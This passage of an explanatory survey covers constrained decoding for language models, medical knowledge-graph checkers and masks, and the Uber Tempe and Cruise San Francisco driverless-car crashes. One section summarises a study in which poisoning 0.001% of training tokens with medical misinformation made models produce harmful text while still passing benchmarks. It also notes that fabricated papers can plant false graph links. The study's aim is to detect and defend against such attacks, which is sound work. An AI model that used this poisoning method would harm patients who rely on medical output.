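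In one example, the model must solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 for x, and the output has room only for the answer. The masked model wrote {"answer": "27"}, which is the value of 2x − 1, not x. Draft-Conditioned Constrained Decoding addresses this by letting the model write a free draft first, then adding the draft to the prompt and applying the mask to a second, structured answer. The draft makes brackets and field names more probable, so α rises, and the model now assigns almost all of the probability to the correct answer, 14.

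The paper compared four conditions on 500 maths problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of its six models, with sizes in billions of weights.

| Model | Free-form | JSON requested | JSON masked | Draft, then mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 24.6 | 20.6 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 71.4 | 71.2 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

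Across all six, the request lowered scores by at most 5.2 points and the mask lowered them by a further 9 to 28, almost the reverse of what Lee and colleagues found. The columns may not be fully comparable, because the masked scores are identical to ones that the paper reports under a stricter rule, which counts an answer only if its format is also valid. That could make masking look worse than it was, but probably not by much, because more than 90% of masked outputs were valid in a related test. Under the stricter rule, the 14B model scored 47.0% with the request alone, so masking did not reduce the share of correct answers available to a program that can read only valid JSON.

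The theory behind the projection cost is also weak when that cost is high. Reddy and colleagues show that masking cannot change average accuracy by more than the square root of half the projection cost. Once the projection cost passes 2, this limit exceeds 100% and rules nothing out. The opening bracket in the allergy example already has a projection cost of 3.2, yet forcing it does not favour "false" over "true", since both valid outputs begin with it. A high projection cost shows that the mask overrode the model, but not whether this affected the answer.

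Nguyen and colleagues defend masking with a proof. They hold the prompt, the expected format and the model's reasoning fixed, and assume that the grammar allows the correct answer. Under these conditions, masking divides the probability of that answer by a product of αs, none greater than 1, so the probability cannot fall.

This is consistent with the binary example. A string such as 10110 has a probability of 1/32 with or without the mask, so masking has not made it less likely. Its probability should have risen to 1/17, but the probability that the mask freed went to 00000 instead. In the PyTorch example, the probability of the correct function rose by less than one percentage point, while that of a wrong one rose by more than 57. Masking can satisfy the proof and still produce many more answers that are valid but wrong.

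The three studies differ in ways that could explain much of the disagreement.

| | Lee and colleagues | Reddy and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Six open-weight (3B to 32B), four commercial | Six open-weight (1B to 14B) | Ten open-weight (1.7B to 27B) |
| What the mask covers | Reasoning and answer | Reasoning and answer | Both, or the answer alone |
| Correct answer in a broken format | Counts | Does not count in the main results | Does not count |
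| Effect of adding the mask | Average loss of 1.6 points | Loss of 9 to 28 points | No loss, often a gain |

How much a mask appears to help depends heavily on the scoring rule. When Nguyen and colleagues added a mask to Gemma2-9B, its score on a set of school maths problems rose from 0% to 86.7%. The mask corrected the format of the model's answers without making it better at maths. Only 0.2% of its unmasked outputs had exactly the right form, and the scoring rule fails even correct JSON if the model wraps it in code-block markers.

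Their results also suggest that masking is harmless when a model already follows the required format. One task was to join the last letters of eight names. Qwen3-8B always produced readable JSON without a mask, and adding one left its accuracy at 34.4%. Llama3-8B never produced readable JSON without a mask. With one, it always did, but only 1.8% of its answers were correct, compared with 15.5% when it could reason in ordinary text before giving the answer in JSON. A mask can therefore enforce the format without producing a sensible answer. Nobody has yet run all three experiments on the same models with the same scoring, so how much masking itself reduces accuracy remains unsettled.

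Some of the gains came from expert knowledge about the answer. For a version of the task with four names, Nguyen and colleagues added a rule that the answer must have exactly four letters. The rule raised Llama3-8B's accuracy from 53.6% to 71.0%. In one case the model had correctly listed o, y, a and a but then wrote "oya", and under the rule it wrote "oyaa". The rule works because it is true of every question in the set. For a maths competition, they limited answers to whole numbers from 0 to 999, so no model could have answered correctly if a problem's answer had been 1,024. Rules about how to reason were less reliable. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped but lowered one model's score by 6.6 points.

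All three groups found that letting the model reason freely and applying the format afterwards usually helps. When Lee and colleagues had models answer in plain text and then reformat the answer in a second step, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in two. The second step can also introduce errors. In Reddy and colleagues' tests of four models, between 16% and 27% of correct drafts led to a wrong final answer. An auditor who read only the draft would have thought the system had solved those problems.

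### Computer code

Lee and colleagues warn against extending their results to code, where a grammar affects more than presentation. A misplaced bracket can stop a program from running or change what it does, so guaranteeing valid syntax is more useful for code than for other kinds of output.

A grammar alone still lets many broken programs through. The line "total = price + tax" is grammatical even if the program has never defined "tax", or if "price" holds text. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025) addresses this for video games that generate code during play, with no programmer to check it. Its parser records which variables exist at each point and what type of value each holds. If the program declares that a variable will hold text, the mask allows only quoted text, other text variables and functions that return text. Together with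 restrictions on the programming language and the functions a script may call, this guarantees that the script finishes without an error. That is a strong form of predictability, but it does not cover whether the script does what it is meant to do, and a script that made a monster impossible to kill could satisfy every rule.

Much of the benefit depends on correcting the distortion. In their AdapTrack experiments, Li and colleagues used the official list of functions in TensorFlow, another machine learning library, as their curated source. They took 1,000 real program files and asked models to fill in a call to a function whose name had changed between versions. Qwen2.5 Coder 7B chose correctly in 21.7% of cases without a mask, 35.6% with one and 49.3% with AdapTrack. On an artificial set built to provoke the problem, the figures were 7.2%, 18.4% and 54.9%. In the artificial tests, backtracking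 required on average about 20% to 60% more calls to the model than plain masking.

The results were less consistent when models wrote whole programs. Li and colleagues used a mask that enforces the type rules of the language TypeScript and counted how many programs passed their tests on the first attempt. These are the percentages for MBPP, a set of short programming tasks.

| Model | No mask | Mask | AdapTrack |
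|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 66.9 | 66.7 | 70.8 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 36.4 | 60.0 | 63.9 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 56.7 | 52.1 | 54.4 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 48.7 | 45.9 | 47.7 |

Masking greatly improved one model's score and slightly lowered the scores of the other three. A perfect type checker should not have lowered any score, because the software always took the most likely token here, and the mask would not have changed a program that passed its tests without it. Li and colleagues therefore attribute the losses to the checker's limitations. The checker sometimes failed to decide within 60 seconds, in which case the software started again, and after 20 restarts it recorded an empty answer.

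These losses are inherited errors. The checker's rules were meant to describe every valid program, and where they leave one out, the model cannot write it, even if it could have written it without the checker. A list of functions can also go out of date, as the drug code in the amiodarone alert did, and the mask would then block every function added since the list was made.

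## Medical knowledge graphs as checks and limits on language models

A list of valid functions can stop a model from calling one that does not exist. Engineers have tried to prevent false medical claims in a similar way with knowledge graphs, which record facts such as "amoxicillin treats strep throat." They can let the model write freely and then compare its text with the graph, or mask its output so that it writes only what the graph contains. Both designs use the graph as the standard for medical truth, so they inherit its gaps and mistakes, but the same gap leads to different errors in each.

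### Checking finished text

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a checker to defend against misinformation in training data. The checker is outside the model, so it does not depend on the model's training. The team found that replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made a model more likely to produce harmful text, although poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks. Three standard remedies did not significantly reduce the harm: telling the model to keep to evidence-based medicine, adding relevant research abstracts to the prompt, and training it further on medical questions and answers. The models had not been trained to follow instructions, which may have weakened the first two remedies.

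The checker works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads a passage and restates its medical claims as triples, such as "aspirin, may treat, headache".
2. A smaller model, trained on searches of the medical database PubMed, finds the closest concepts and relation in the graph. It can match "lung cancer" to "lung carcinoma", for instance.
3. The software looks up the matched triple. If the graph contains it, the claim counts as true. Otherwise it counts as false.
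4. If the original claim was negative, the software reverses the verdict.

Step 3 treats everything missing from the graph as false, so a true claim that the graph lacks will raise a false alarm. The same gap can cause step 4 to miss a harmful claim. Suppose a passage wrongly states that an operation does not help with a condition it usually cures. If the graph has no link between the two, the software judges it false that the operation helps and true that it does not, so it accepts the passage. This matters because the prompt used to produce the misinformation suggested describing procedures as ineffective for their usual purpose.

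The researchers used a version of the BIOS graph that holds 416,302 triples about 21,706 concepts. A program compiled BIOS from medical papers, so it is only loosely a curated source. The checker largely compares what one program extracted from a passage with what another extracted from the literature.

The researchers tested the checker by having poisoned and clean models complete short prompts, such as the name of a disease followed by "treatment", and having people judge whether the results were harmful. The checker caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of these two figures, was 85.7%.

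### When harmful text is rare

Precision depends on how common harmful passages are, and they were very common in this test. The published rates are enough to work out how common. If h is the share of passages that were harmful, then as shares of all passages

false alarms = 0.919h × (1 / 0.803 − 1) = 0.225h

missed harms = (1 − 0.919)h = 0.081h

The checker's accuracy was 78.1%, so missed harmful passages and false alarms together made up the other 21.9%. That makes h, the share of passages that were harmful, about 0.71. False alarms were then about 16% of all passages, or 56% of the harmless ones.

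A program that flagged every passage in the test would therefore have had a precision of 71%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 83%. The checker's F1 of 85.7% is only slightly better.

The table shows what would happen with 10,000 passages if the checker kept the same rates of detection and false alarm.

| Share of passages that are harmful | Harmful and flagged | Harmless and flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
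| 71%, as in the test | 6,570 | 1,610 | 80% |
| 10% | 920 | 5,080 | 15% |
| 1% | 92 | 5,590 | 1.6% |

If 1% of 10,000 passages were harmful, reviewers would have to read about 5,680 flagged passages to find 92 harmful ones. The checker would still be of some use, because only 8 of the 4,320 unflagged passages would be harmful, or 0.2% instead of 1%. But for even half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 56% to below 1%.

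Better extraction would help. Alber and colleagues also tested the checker with manually extracted triples, and those results imply that it flagged about 22% of harmless passages. Newer models may extract triples as well as people do, but even then, only about 4% of the passages it flagged would be harmful if 1% of all passages were.

The lookup itself worked well. When the researchers skipped the text and tested the software on triples taken from the graph, and on scrambled versions absent from it, the software had perfect precision and 98.8% recall. In that test the graph was right by definition. The remaining errors must come mostly from matching ordinary medical language to the graph and from true facts that the graph lacks.

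The researchers also tried UMLS, a medical vocabulary maintained by the US National Institutes of Health. It has few links other than synonyms, and no path of links from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it. The researchers estimated that it captured only about 11% of the true relations in the test. The checker still caught more harmful passages with UMLS than with BIOS (94.5% against 91.9%) because it flagged almost everything, and its precision fell to 72.1%. A high detection rate can therefore result from a poor graph, so developers who report a detection rate should also report the false alarm rate.

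### Writing only paths from the graph

The second design masks the model's output, as a grammar does, but takes its rules from the graph. In graph-constrained reasoning (GCR), introduced in 2024, software collects the graph paths that start from the things named in a question. It stores them in a prefix tree, where paths that begin the same way share a branch. According to *ReFactX* (2025), a language model trained for the task then writes several paths through this tree and suggests an answer for each. A more powerful model reads the paths and suggested answers and gives the final answer.

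The mask guarantees that every path exists in the graph, whereas an earlier method, RoG, could invent paths. However, GCR's guarantee does not cover the final answer, which the second model can take from the paths or from its own memory.

Later methods vary the size of the tree and when the mask applies. ReFactX uses a larger tree than the ones GCR builds for each question. In Decoding on Graphs, by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), the model alternates between free text and triples from the graph. After each triple, the software adds the neighbouring triples to the set the model may write next.

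Allowing longer paths takes much more computation. If every node had 50 links, a starting point would have 50 paths of one link, 2,500 of two and 125,000 of three. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (2025) limited GCR to two links for this reason, so GCR could not reach some answers. It still scored 58.5% on that paper's questions, compared with 44.1% for Plan-on-Graph, in which a model explores the graph step by step without a mask.

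Staying inside the graph seems to be easier than finding the right part of it. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025) found that GCR performed only moderately on a new set of questions. LLaMA2-7B, a small and fairly old model, answered 73.8% of the questions correctly when given the relevant part of the graph, more than any larger model tested without it. *Foresight-over-Graph* (2026) examined wrong answers from methods that use a graph to guide reasoning. The most common cause was following a wrong path early on, after which the model could hardly get back to the right evidence.

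### Why a valid path can be wrong

A path can pass the mask and still be false, because the mask checks only that each link is in the graph. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* against confusing such restrictions with checks that the output is correct.

Suppose 95% of a graph's links are correct and errors are independent. A path of three links is then entirely correct with probability 0.95³, or 86%. If the graph contains 80% of true links, coverage falls faster with path length, and a true path of three links is fully present with probability 0.80³, or 51%.

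| Links in the path | Every link correct (95% each) | True path fully present (80% each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% |
| 2 | 90% | 64% |
| 3 | 86% | 51% |
| 4 | 81% | 41% |

These figures don't predict a system's accuracy, because a model may prefer true paths to false ones and more than one path may lead to the answer. With two separate three-link paths, the chance that at least one is complete rises from 51% to 76%. Errors also tend to cluster, for example when many links come from one unreliable source. Clustered errors affect fewer paths, but some of those paths contain several false links.

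When the graph lacks the right path, masking can force the model onto a wrong one. Suppose a doctor asks which antibiotic to give a patient who has strep throat and is allergic to penicillin. Azithromycin is a common choice, but the graph links strep throat only to amoxicillin, which is a type of penicillin. The model might give azithromycin a probability of 90% and amoxicillin 10%. The mask removes azithromycin, which raises amoxicillin to 100%. The graph's link is correct, but amoxicillin is dangerous for this patient. A second model that reads the path may detect the conflict with the allergy, but the mask doesn't ensure that it will.

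Li and Song (2026), in *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence*, treat the hard limit as the extreme case of a soft one. A soft limit multiplies the probability of each path by e^(−λE), where E measures how far the path departs from the graph and λ is a weight that the designers choose. The results are then scaled to sum to 1. If λE is 2 for azithromycin and 0 for amoxicillin, azithromycin's probability is 55%. If azithromycin's λE rises to 5, its probability falls to 6%, and as λ approaches infinity, the probability approaches zero, which is the hard limit. A soft limit can therefore preserve a true answer that is missing from the graph, but it could also preserve an invented drug.

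*Constrained Entity Selection under Partial Knowledge for LLM-Based Knowledge Graph QA* (2026) treats a missing fact as unknown, not false, so gaps in the graph don't rule out correct answers. The method was tested on prepared lists of candidate answers, with every link in the graph assumed to be true. According to the paper, false links could make the method reject right answers or support wrong ones.

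### Results on incomplete graphs

*Explore-over-Graph* (El Khatib and Difallah, 2026) compared question answering on complete graphs and on copies that lacked 40% of the links needed to answer each question. One method tested, Think-on-Graph (ToG), lets a language model choose which existing links to follow. The paper's own method, XoG, also predicts missing links from patterns in the rest of the graph. These are the percentages of correct answers on WebQSP, a set of general-knowledge questions.

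| Model | No graph | ToG, complete | ToG, 40% removed | XoG, complete | XoG, 40% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 76.9 | 63.4 | 83.7 | 77.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.1 | 86.2 | 78.6 | 87.3 | 83.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7 | 85.8 | 78.6 | 89.2 | 85.4 |

ToG improved GPT-5.5's score by about 7 points with a complete graph, but with the incomplete one, the score was slightly lower than with no graph. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell far more, so a stronger model seems to make up for some of the missing links. ToG does not mask the model's output as GCR does, so these results do not show how far GCR's accuracy would fall. But a strict mask might well do worse, because it gives the model fewer ways to work around missing links.

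*Topology-Aware Reasoning over Incomplete Knowledge Graph with Graph-Based Soft Prompting* (2026) found a similar pattern on a harder set of questions. When links were removed, ToG's score fell by 18.2 points, while the score of a method that gives the model a summary of the surrounding graph fell by 10.8.

XoG's advantage depended on predicting the missing links. Without this step, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on the incomplete graph fell from 77.6% to 62.0%. But a predicted link is a guess that an auditor will not find in the curated source, so XoG gives up part of the guarantee in exchange for accuracy.

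El Khatib and Difallah removed links at random, but they point out that real gaps are uneven and often concern obscure subjects. A medical graph could therefore cover common diseases well and rare ones badly. A test on common diseases would then make the graph look safer than it is for patients with rare ones.

### How biomedical links go wrong

Some false links begin as extraction mistakes. A program that builds a graph from papers may miss the word "not" or read a suggestion as a finding. Yang, Xu and colleagues showed in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* that a fabricated paper can also plant a false link.

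Other errors arise when software merges two concepts under one identifier. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) note in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* that "AF" can mean atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, or afebrile, meaning without fever. If a paper reported that AF patients could stop taking antibiotics, and meant afebrile, a program that misread the abbreviation might link stopping antibiotics to atrial fibrillation. The opposite mistake is to treat two names for one disease as separate concepts, which splits the facts about it between two nodes.

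Loose matching creates the same problem in a checker. Alber and colleagues' software initially accepted the nearest concept in the graph even when an exact match existed. Giving exact matches priority raised the share of harmful triples it caught from 74.0% to 81.2% but lowered precision from 82.4% to 79.6%.

Links also leave out context. The triple "paracetamol, may treat, pain" has no place for a dose, so a passage that recommended ten times the safe dose could yield this triple and pass the check. Two opposite links can also both be true in different contexts. For example, doctors prescribe beta blockers for chronic heart failure but generally avoid starting them during an acute episode. Alber and colleagues wrote a list of relations that should exclude each other, such as "may treat" and "contraindication". In the beta blocker case, this list would wrongly rule out one of the two links.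 They left the list out of their main experiments because hand-written logic would become impractical for graphs with many relations.

*Condition-Gated Reasoning for Context-Dependent Biomedical Question Answering* (2026) attaches conditions to links and removes links that do not fit the case. In the strep throat example, a condition on the amoxicillin link could exclude patients with a penicillin allergy. Somebody has to record each condition first, which adds another kind of coverage to maintain. *VeriLLMed* (2026), a tool for finding faults in medical models, uses a language model to discard paths that are valid in the graph but clinically irrelevant to the patient, so a learned system is again judging relevance.

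Facts also go out of date. *Improving Biomedical Knowledge Graph Quality* (Cortes, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of the Gene Ontology, a widely used database of what genes do. The study found that ten years of changes to the database's entries led to different interpretations of the same experiments.

Cortes and colleagues propose common standards for biomedical graphs. They reviewed 16 graphs for access, provenance (the record of where each link came from), documentation, updates, evaluation and licensing. Reviewers marked most criteria yes or no and counted partial compliance as yes. Even so, only one graph, RTX-KG2, met every criterion. Seven had a public place to request corrections, and nine had clearly identified stable versions. Without old versions, an auditor may be unable to find out what a graph contained when a system gave a particular answer. Wright's group had a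 similar problem and needed backup tapes to learn what a hospital rule had once contained.

Systems built on these graphs may assume that such records exist. For example, *TTFT-Aware Graph Chain-of-Thought* (2026), which retrieves paths from a medical knowledge graph for a language model to cite, assumes that the graph is vetted and has regular snapshots and explicit provenance.

The reviewers assessed documentation and did not test whether the links were true, so a graph could meet every criterion and still contain many false links. The 95% in the path calculation is also untested; it is an assumption. For comparison, retracted papers affected about 0.6% of the reactions in Reactome, but that is only one kind of error in a database compiled by hand. The checker's results with GPT-4's extraction and BIOS imply that it rejected nearly half of the harmless triples. That figure gives a rough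 idea of the combined effect of extraction faults, matching faults and missing links, which only an expert review of a random sample could separate.

### False alarms, missed harms and forced answers

A false alarm mainly wastes the reviewer's time, because the reviewer can see the flagged passage and overrule the checker. But if more than 98 of every 100 flags are false, reviewers will probably start to dismiss them without reading them, as nurses did with the isolation alert at the Mayo Clinic. The false alarms would then also lead reviewers to miss real harms.

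A missed harm is more dangerous because nobody has a reason to look at the passage again. Readers who know a checker has passed it may trust it more. Still, the checker has not changed the text, so the patient gets the same advice as they would without the checker.

When the model is forced into a wrong answer, the built-in structure causes the error. In the strep throat example, the model would usually have named a suitable drug without the mask. The masked answer also comes with a path that a doctor can look up and confirm. This helps if the path contains a false link, because an auditor can find the link and the graph's maintainers can correct it for every later question. If a link is missing, every step in the path may be true, and the auditor has to know what should have been there.

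Designers can make forced answers less likely by adding "no supported answer" to the tree and having the software choose it when the mask blocks most of the model's probability. In the example, the mask blocked 90%, so the software could have warned the doctor instead of suggesting amoxicillin. Such a system would often decline to answer. If the graph contained 80% of the links and each answer had only one route, the graph would lack a complete path for about half of all three-link questions.

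## Two driverless-car crashes traced to hand-written assumptions

A medical system can decline to answer when it lacks a fact, but a moving car has to do something, so its designers must decide in advance how it will respond to an object it can't identify or a collision it has misjudged. Such decisions contributed to serious harm in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and in San Francisco in 2023. Both cars had separate modules for perceiving objects, predicting their movements and planning what to do, and both recorded the modules' output, so investigators could trace much of each crash to particular assumptions.

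### How Uber's test car predicted movement

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a 49-year-old pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how the software got from a detected object to a predicted path:

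1. Radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) detected an object, and the software classified it as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other".
2. The software gave the object a goal typical of its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would usually get the goal of continuing along that lane.
3. It combined the goal with the object's tracking history, meaning the places where it had already detected the object, to predict possible paths.
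4. If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the software changed the car's speed or direction.

The designers had built several assumptions into these steps. Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored the object's tracking history and started again. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other" and treated them as static, so they counted as obstacles only if they were already in the car's path. It also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that they would cross, but only from their measured speed and only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

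Losing the history matters because a single position doesn't show whether something is moving. Suppose the software detects a person 6 metres to the left of the car's lane and, a second later, 4.5 metres from it. From the two positions, it can work out that the person will reach the lane in three more seconds. If the software changes the person's class in between and drops the first position, it has only an object 4.5 metres away that might be standing still.

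The car first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was 350 feet (107 metres) away. The table shows how the software interpreted her from then on. In the table, "next lane" means the lane to the left of the car's.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
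| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never predicted that she would walk across the road. Most times it reclassified her, it treated her as standing still. When it then classified her as a vehicle or bicycle twice in a row, it expected her to travel along the road with the traffic. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking, but 0.3 seconds later that plan no longer worked.

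The role of the crosswalk rule is less clear. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical companion to the final report, the software never classified her as a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk. The final report repeats this, but it also explains that the software could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks and just did not predict that they would cross. If so, the crosswalk rule never applied to her, because the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The rule would have mattered if the software had classified her correctly but not consistently.

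### A second without braking

When the car first detected the pedestrian, it had ample room to stop. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared (m/s²). From 44 mph, or 19.7 metres per second, the stopping distance at that rate is

v² / (2a) = 19.7² / (2 × 7) ≈ 28 metres

This is about a quarter of the 107 metres available, but it ignores the time that braking takes to build up. The designers had limited the software to increasing the braking by at most 5 m/s² each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. This raises the stopping distance to about 41 metres, which the car covered in just over two seconds at 44 mph. The software thus had about three and a half seconds after first detecting the pedestrian in which a correct prediction would still have let the car stop in time.

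The software recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, with about 22 metres left. By then, stopping required harder or more sudden braking than the two limits allowed, which the designers defined as an emergency. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. Uber told the NTSB it added this pause because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The software did not warn the operator when the pause began.

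After the one-second delay, the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently, even though hard braking might have made the impact less severe. In Tempe, the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

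The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of what the pause cost. Full braking at 7 m/s² from 22 metres away would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph. But the software could not apply full braking at once, and with its limit on how fast braking could build up, the impact speed would have been about 35 mph. Removing the pause alone would therefore have made only a small difference. (These figures leave out the chance that a slower car would have given her time to walk clear.)

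The Volvo also had factory-fitted emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. It switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also found that a standard car of the same model either avoided a moving dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

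### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's inattention, rather than the software, as the probable cause. She failed to watch the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Her account was streaming a television show the whole time. While the car was moving, she looked down towards where she had put the phone 34% of the time. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up again about 1 second before it. The agency estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond.

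The NTSB also listed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk, poor supervision of its operators and failure to do enough about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a system that rarely fails, as contributing factors. It attributed these failures to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed two factors outside Uber's control: the pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona did not oversee testing sufficiently.

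About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but Uber rarely checked the recordings. The smaller crew and lack of monitoring made the braking rules more dangerous, because suppressing the brakes for a second is defensible only if somebody is ready to brake.

Uber's staff also knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks. The company trained operators to handle jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they routinely met real ones while the cars were driving themselves. Uber's cars had driven the route of the crash about 50,000 times. The software's rules left out jaywalkers even though the company had taught its operators to expect them.

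### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. The new software kept an object's tracking history when its class changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross at any point on the road. It no longer suppressed braking, and it would brake hard even when that could only make a collision less severe. It could also increase braking four times as fast. By the same rough calculation as before, braking under the new limits, starting 1.2 seconds before impact, would have slowed the car to about 23 mph.

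Uber moved its radars to a different frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's braking commands should take priority. Volvo's emergency braking then stayed on. Uber also put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that sounded a chime if the person at the wheel looked away for several seconds.

At the NTSB's request, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a later version of the software. It correctly classified the pedestrian from 88 metres away and began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact. The test does not show that correcting the rules would have been enough, because the new version also classified her as a pedestrian, which the old one never did, and the NTSB notes that it contained other changes too. To find out how much the rules contributed, Uber would have had to run the new rules with the old, unsteady classifications.

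### The Cruise pull-over in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her at 18.6 mph, and one of its front wheels ran over her. It stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove forward about 20 feet (6 metres) to pull over, dragging her underneath at up to 7.7 mph. She suffered serious injuries.

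Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and filed a redacted version of the analysis with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). The software estimated a collision's severity partly from the type of object hit and the side of the car that hit it. It made an emergency stop after the most severe collisions and moved the car to the outermost lane, away from traffic, after less severe ones.

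Cruise had avoided one of the assumptions behind the Tempe crash. When choosing how to respond to a collision, its software treated anything other than a motor vehicle or large object as a vulnerable person, including objects it could not classify. The software lost track of what the pedestrian was shortly before the car hit her, but Exponent found that this uncertainty did not contribute to the decision to pull over.

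The software used its most recent tracking information to determine which side of the car had made contact with the pedestrian. By then she was so close that the lidar sensors responsible for this could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car when she was in front of it, recorded a side impact and directed the car to pull over.

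The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should not have needed to move. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software determined that the car had not yet reached an acceptable place to stop. The rule worked as its designers intended, but it relied on a false map entry. This is an inherited error, like the alert that kept checking for an old drug code.

A different rule probably made the pedestrian's injuries less severe. As the car dragged her, her body resisted its movement, and one rear wheel turned by a different amount from the others. The software treated the mismatch as a malfunction and stopped the car. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. The software still had not recognised that a person was under the car, although her feet and lower legs were visible to one of the car's cameras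 the whole time.

Koopman, a safety engineer, argues that a car should not move after a collision until it has established where every vulnerable person is, including anyone underneath it. He thinks a short wait for remote staff would have been justified. Cruise's remote assistants connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman suggests Cruise may have favoured quick pull-overs because people had criticised its cars for blocking streets. If so, the rule reflected a reasonable concern about traffic but had no exception for a collision in which the car did not know where the victim was.

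### Which faults were in the written rules

The table groups the faults by where they arose. The NTSB does not describe how Uber's classifier worked, but it was presumably at least partly learned.

| Crash | What went wrong | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe | The class kept changing and was never "pedestrian" | Classifier, presumably learned |
| Tempe | The software dropped the tracking history and treated "other" objects as static | Written rules |
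| Tempe | The software withheld hard braking | Written rules |
| San Francisco | The software recorded a frontal collision as a side impact | Tracking and collision detection; the redacted report does not show how much was learned |
| San Francisco | The car moved with a person underneath | Written pull-over rule |
| San Francisco | The car did not register that it was in the outermost lane | Map |

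The classifier's mistakes in Tempe need not have been fatal on their own. A class that changes several times in three seconds is a sign that the classification is unreliable, and a cautious rule could have slowed the car for that reason. The actual rules discarded this evidence. Each time, they sent the planner a definite prediction based on the latest class, with nothing to indicate that it was little better than a guess. Even if the class was wrong, a record of the pedestrian's positions would have shown that she was moving sideways towards the car's lane.

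The errors in San Francisco also combined. With a correct location, the software would have made an emergency stop, and with a correct map, it would have accepted the place where it had already stopped. A rule against moving after hitting a person would have kept the car stopped despite both errors. The rule might have left some cars blocking traffic unnecessarily, which is a much smaller harm.

What happened just before the San Francisco collision is evidence against the learned part of Cruise's system, which predicted how people and vehicles would move. It correctly predicted that the pedestrian would cross the taxi's lane, even though the signal was against her. But it also predicted that she would be gone by the time the taxi arrived, so the taxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in its lane. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for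 a pedestrian in a crosswalk. If Cruise had made that a hard constraint, the taxi would probably have been going more slowly when the Nissan hit her.

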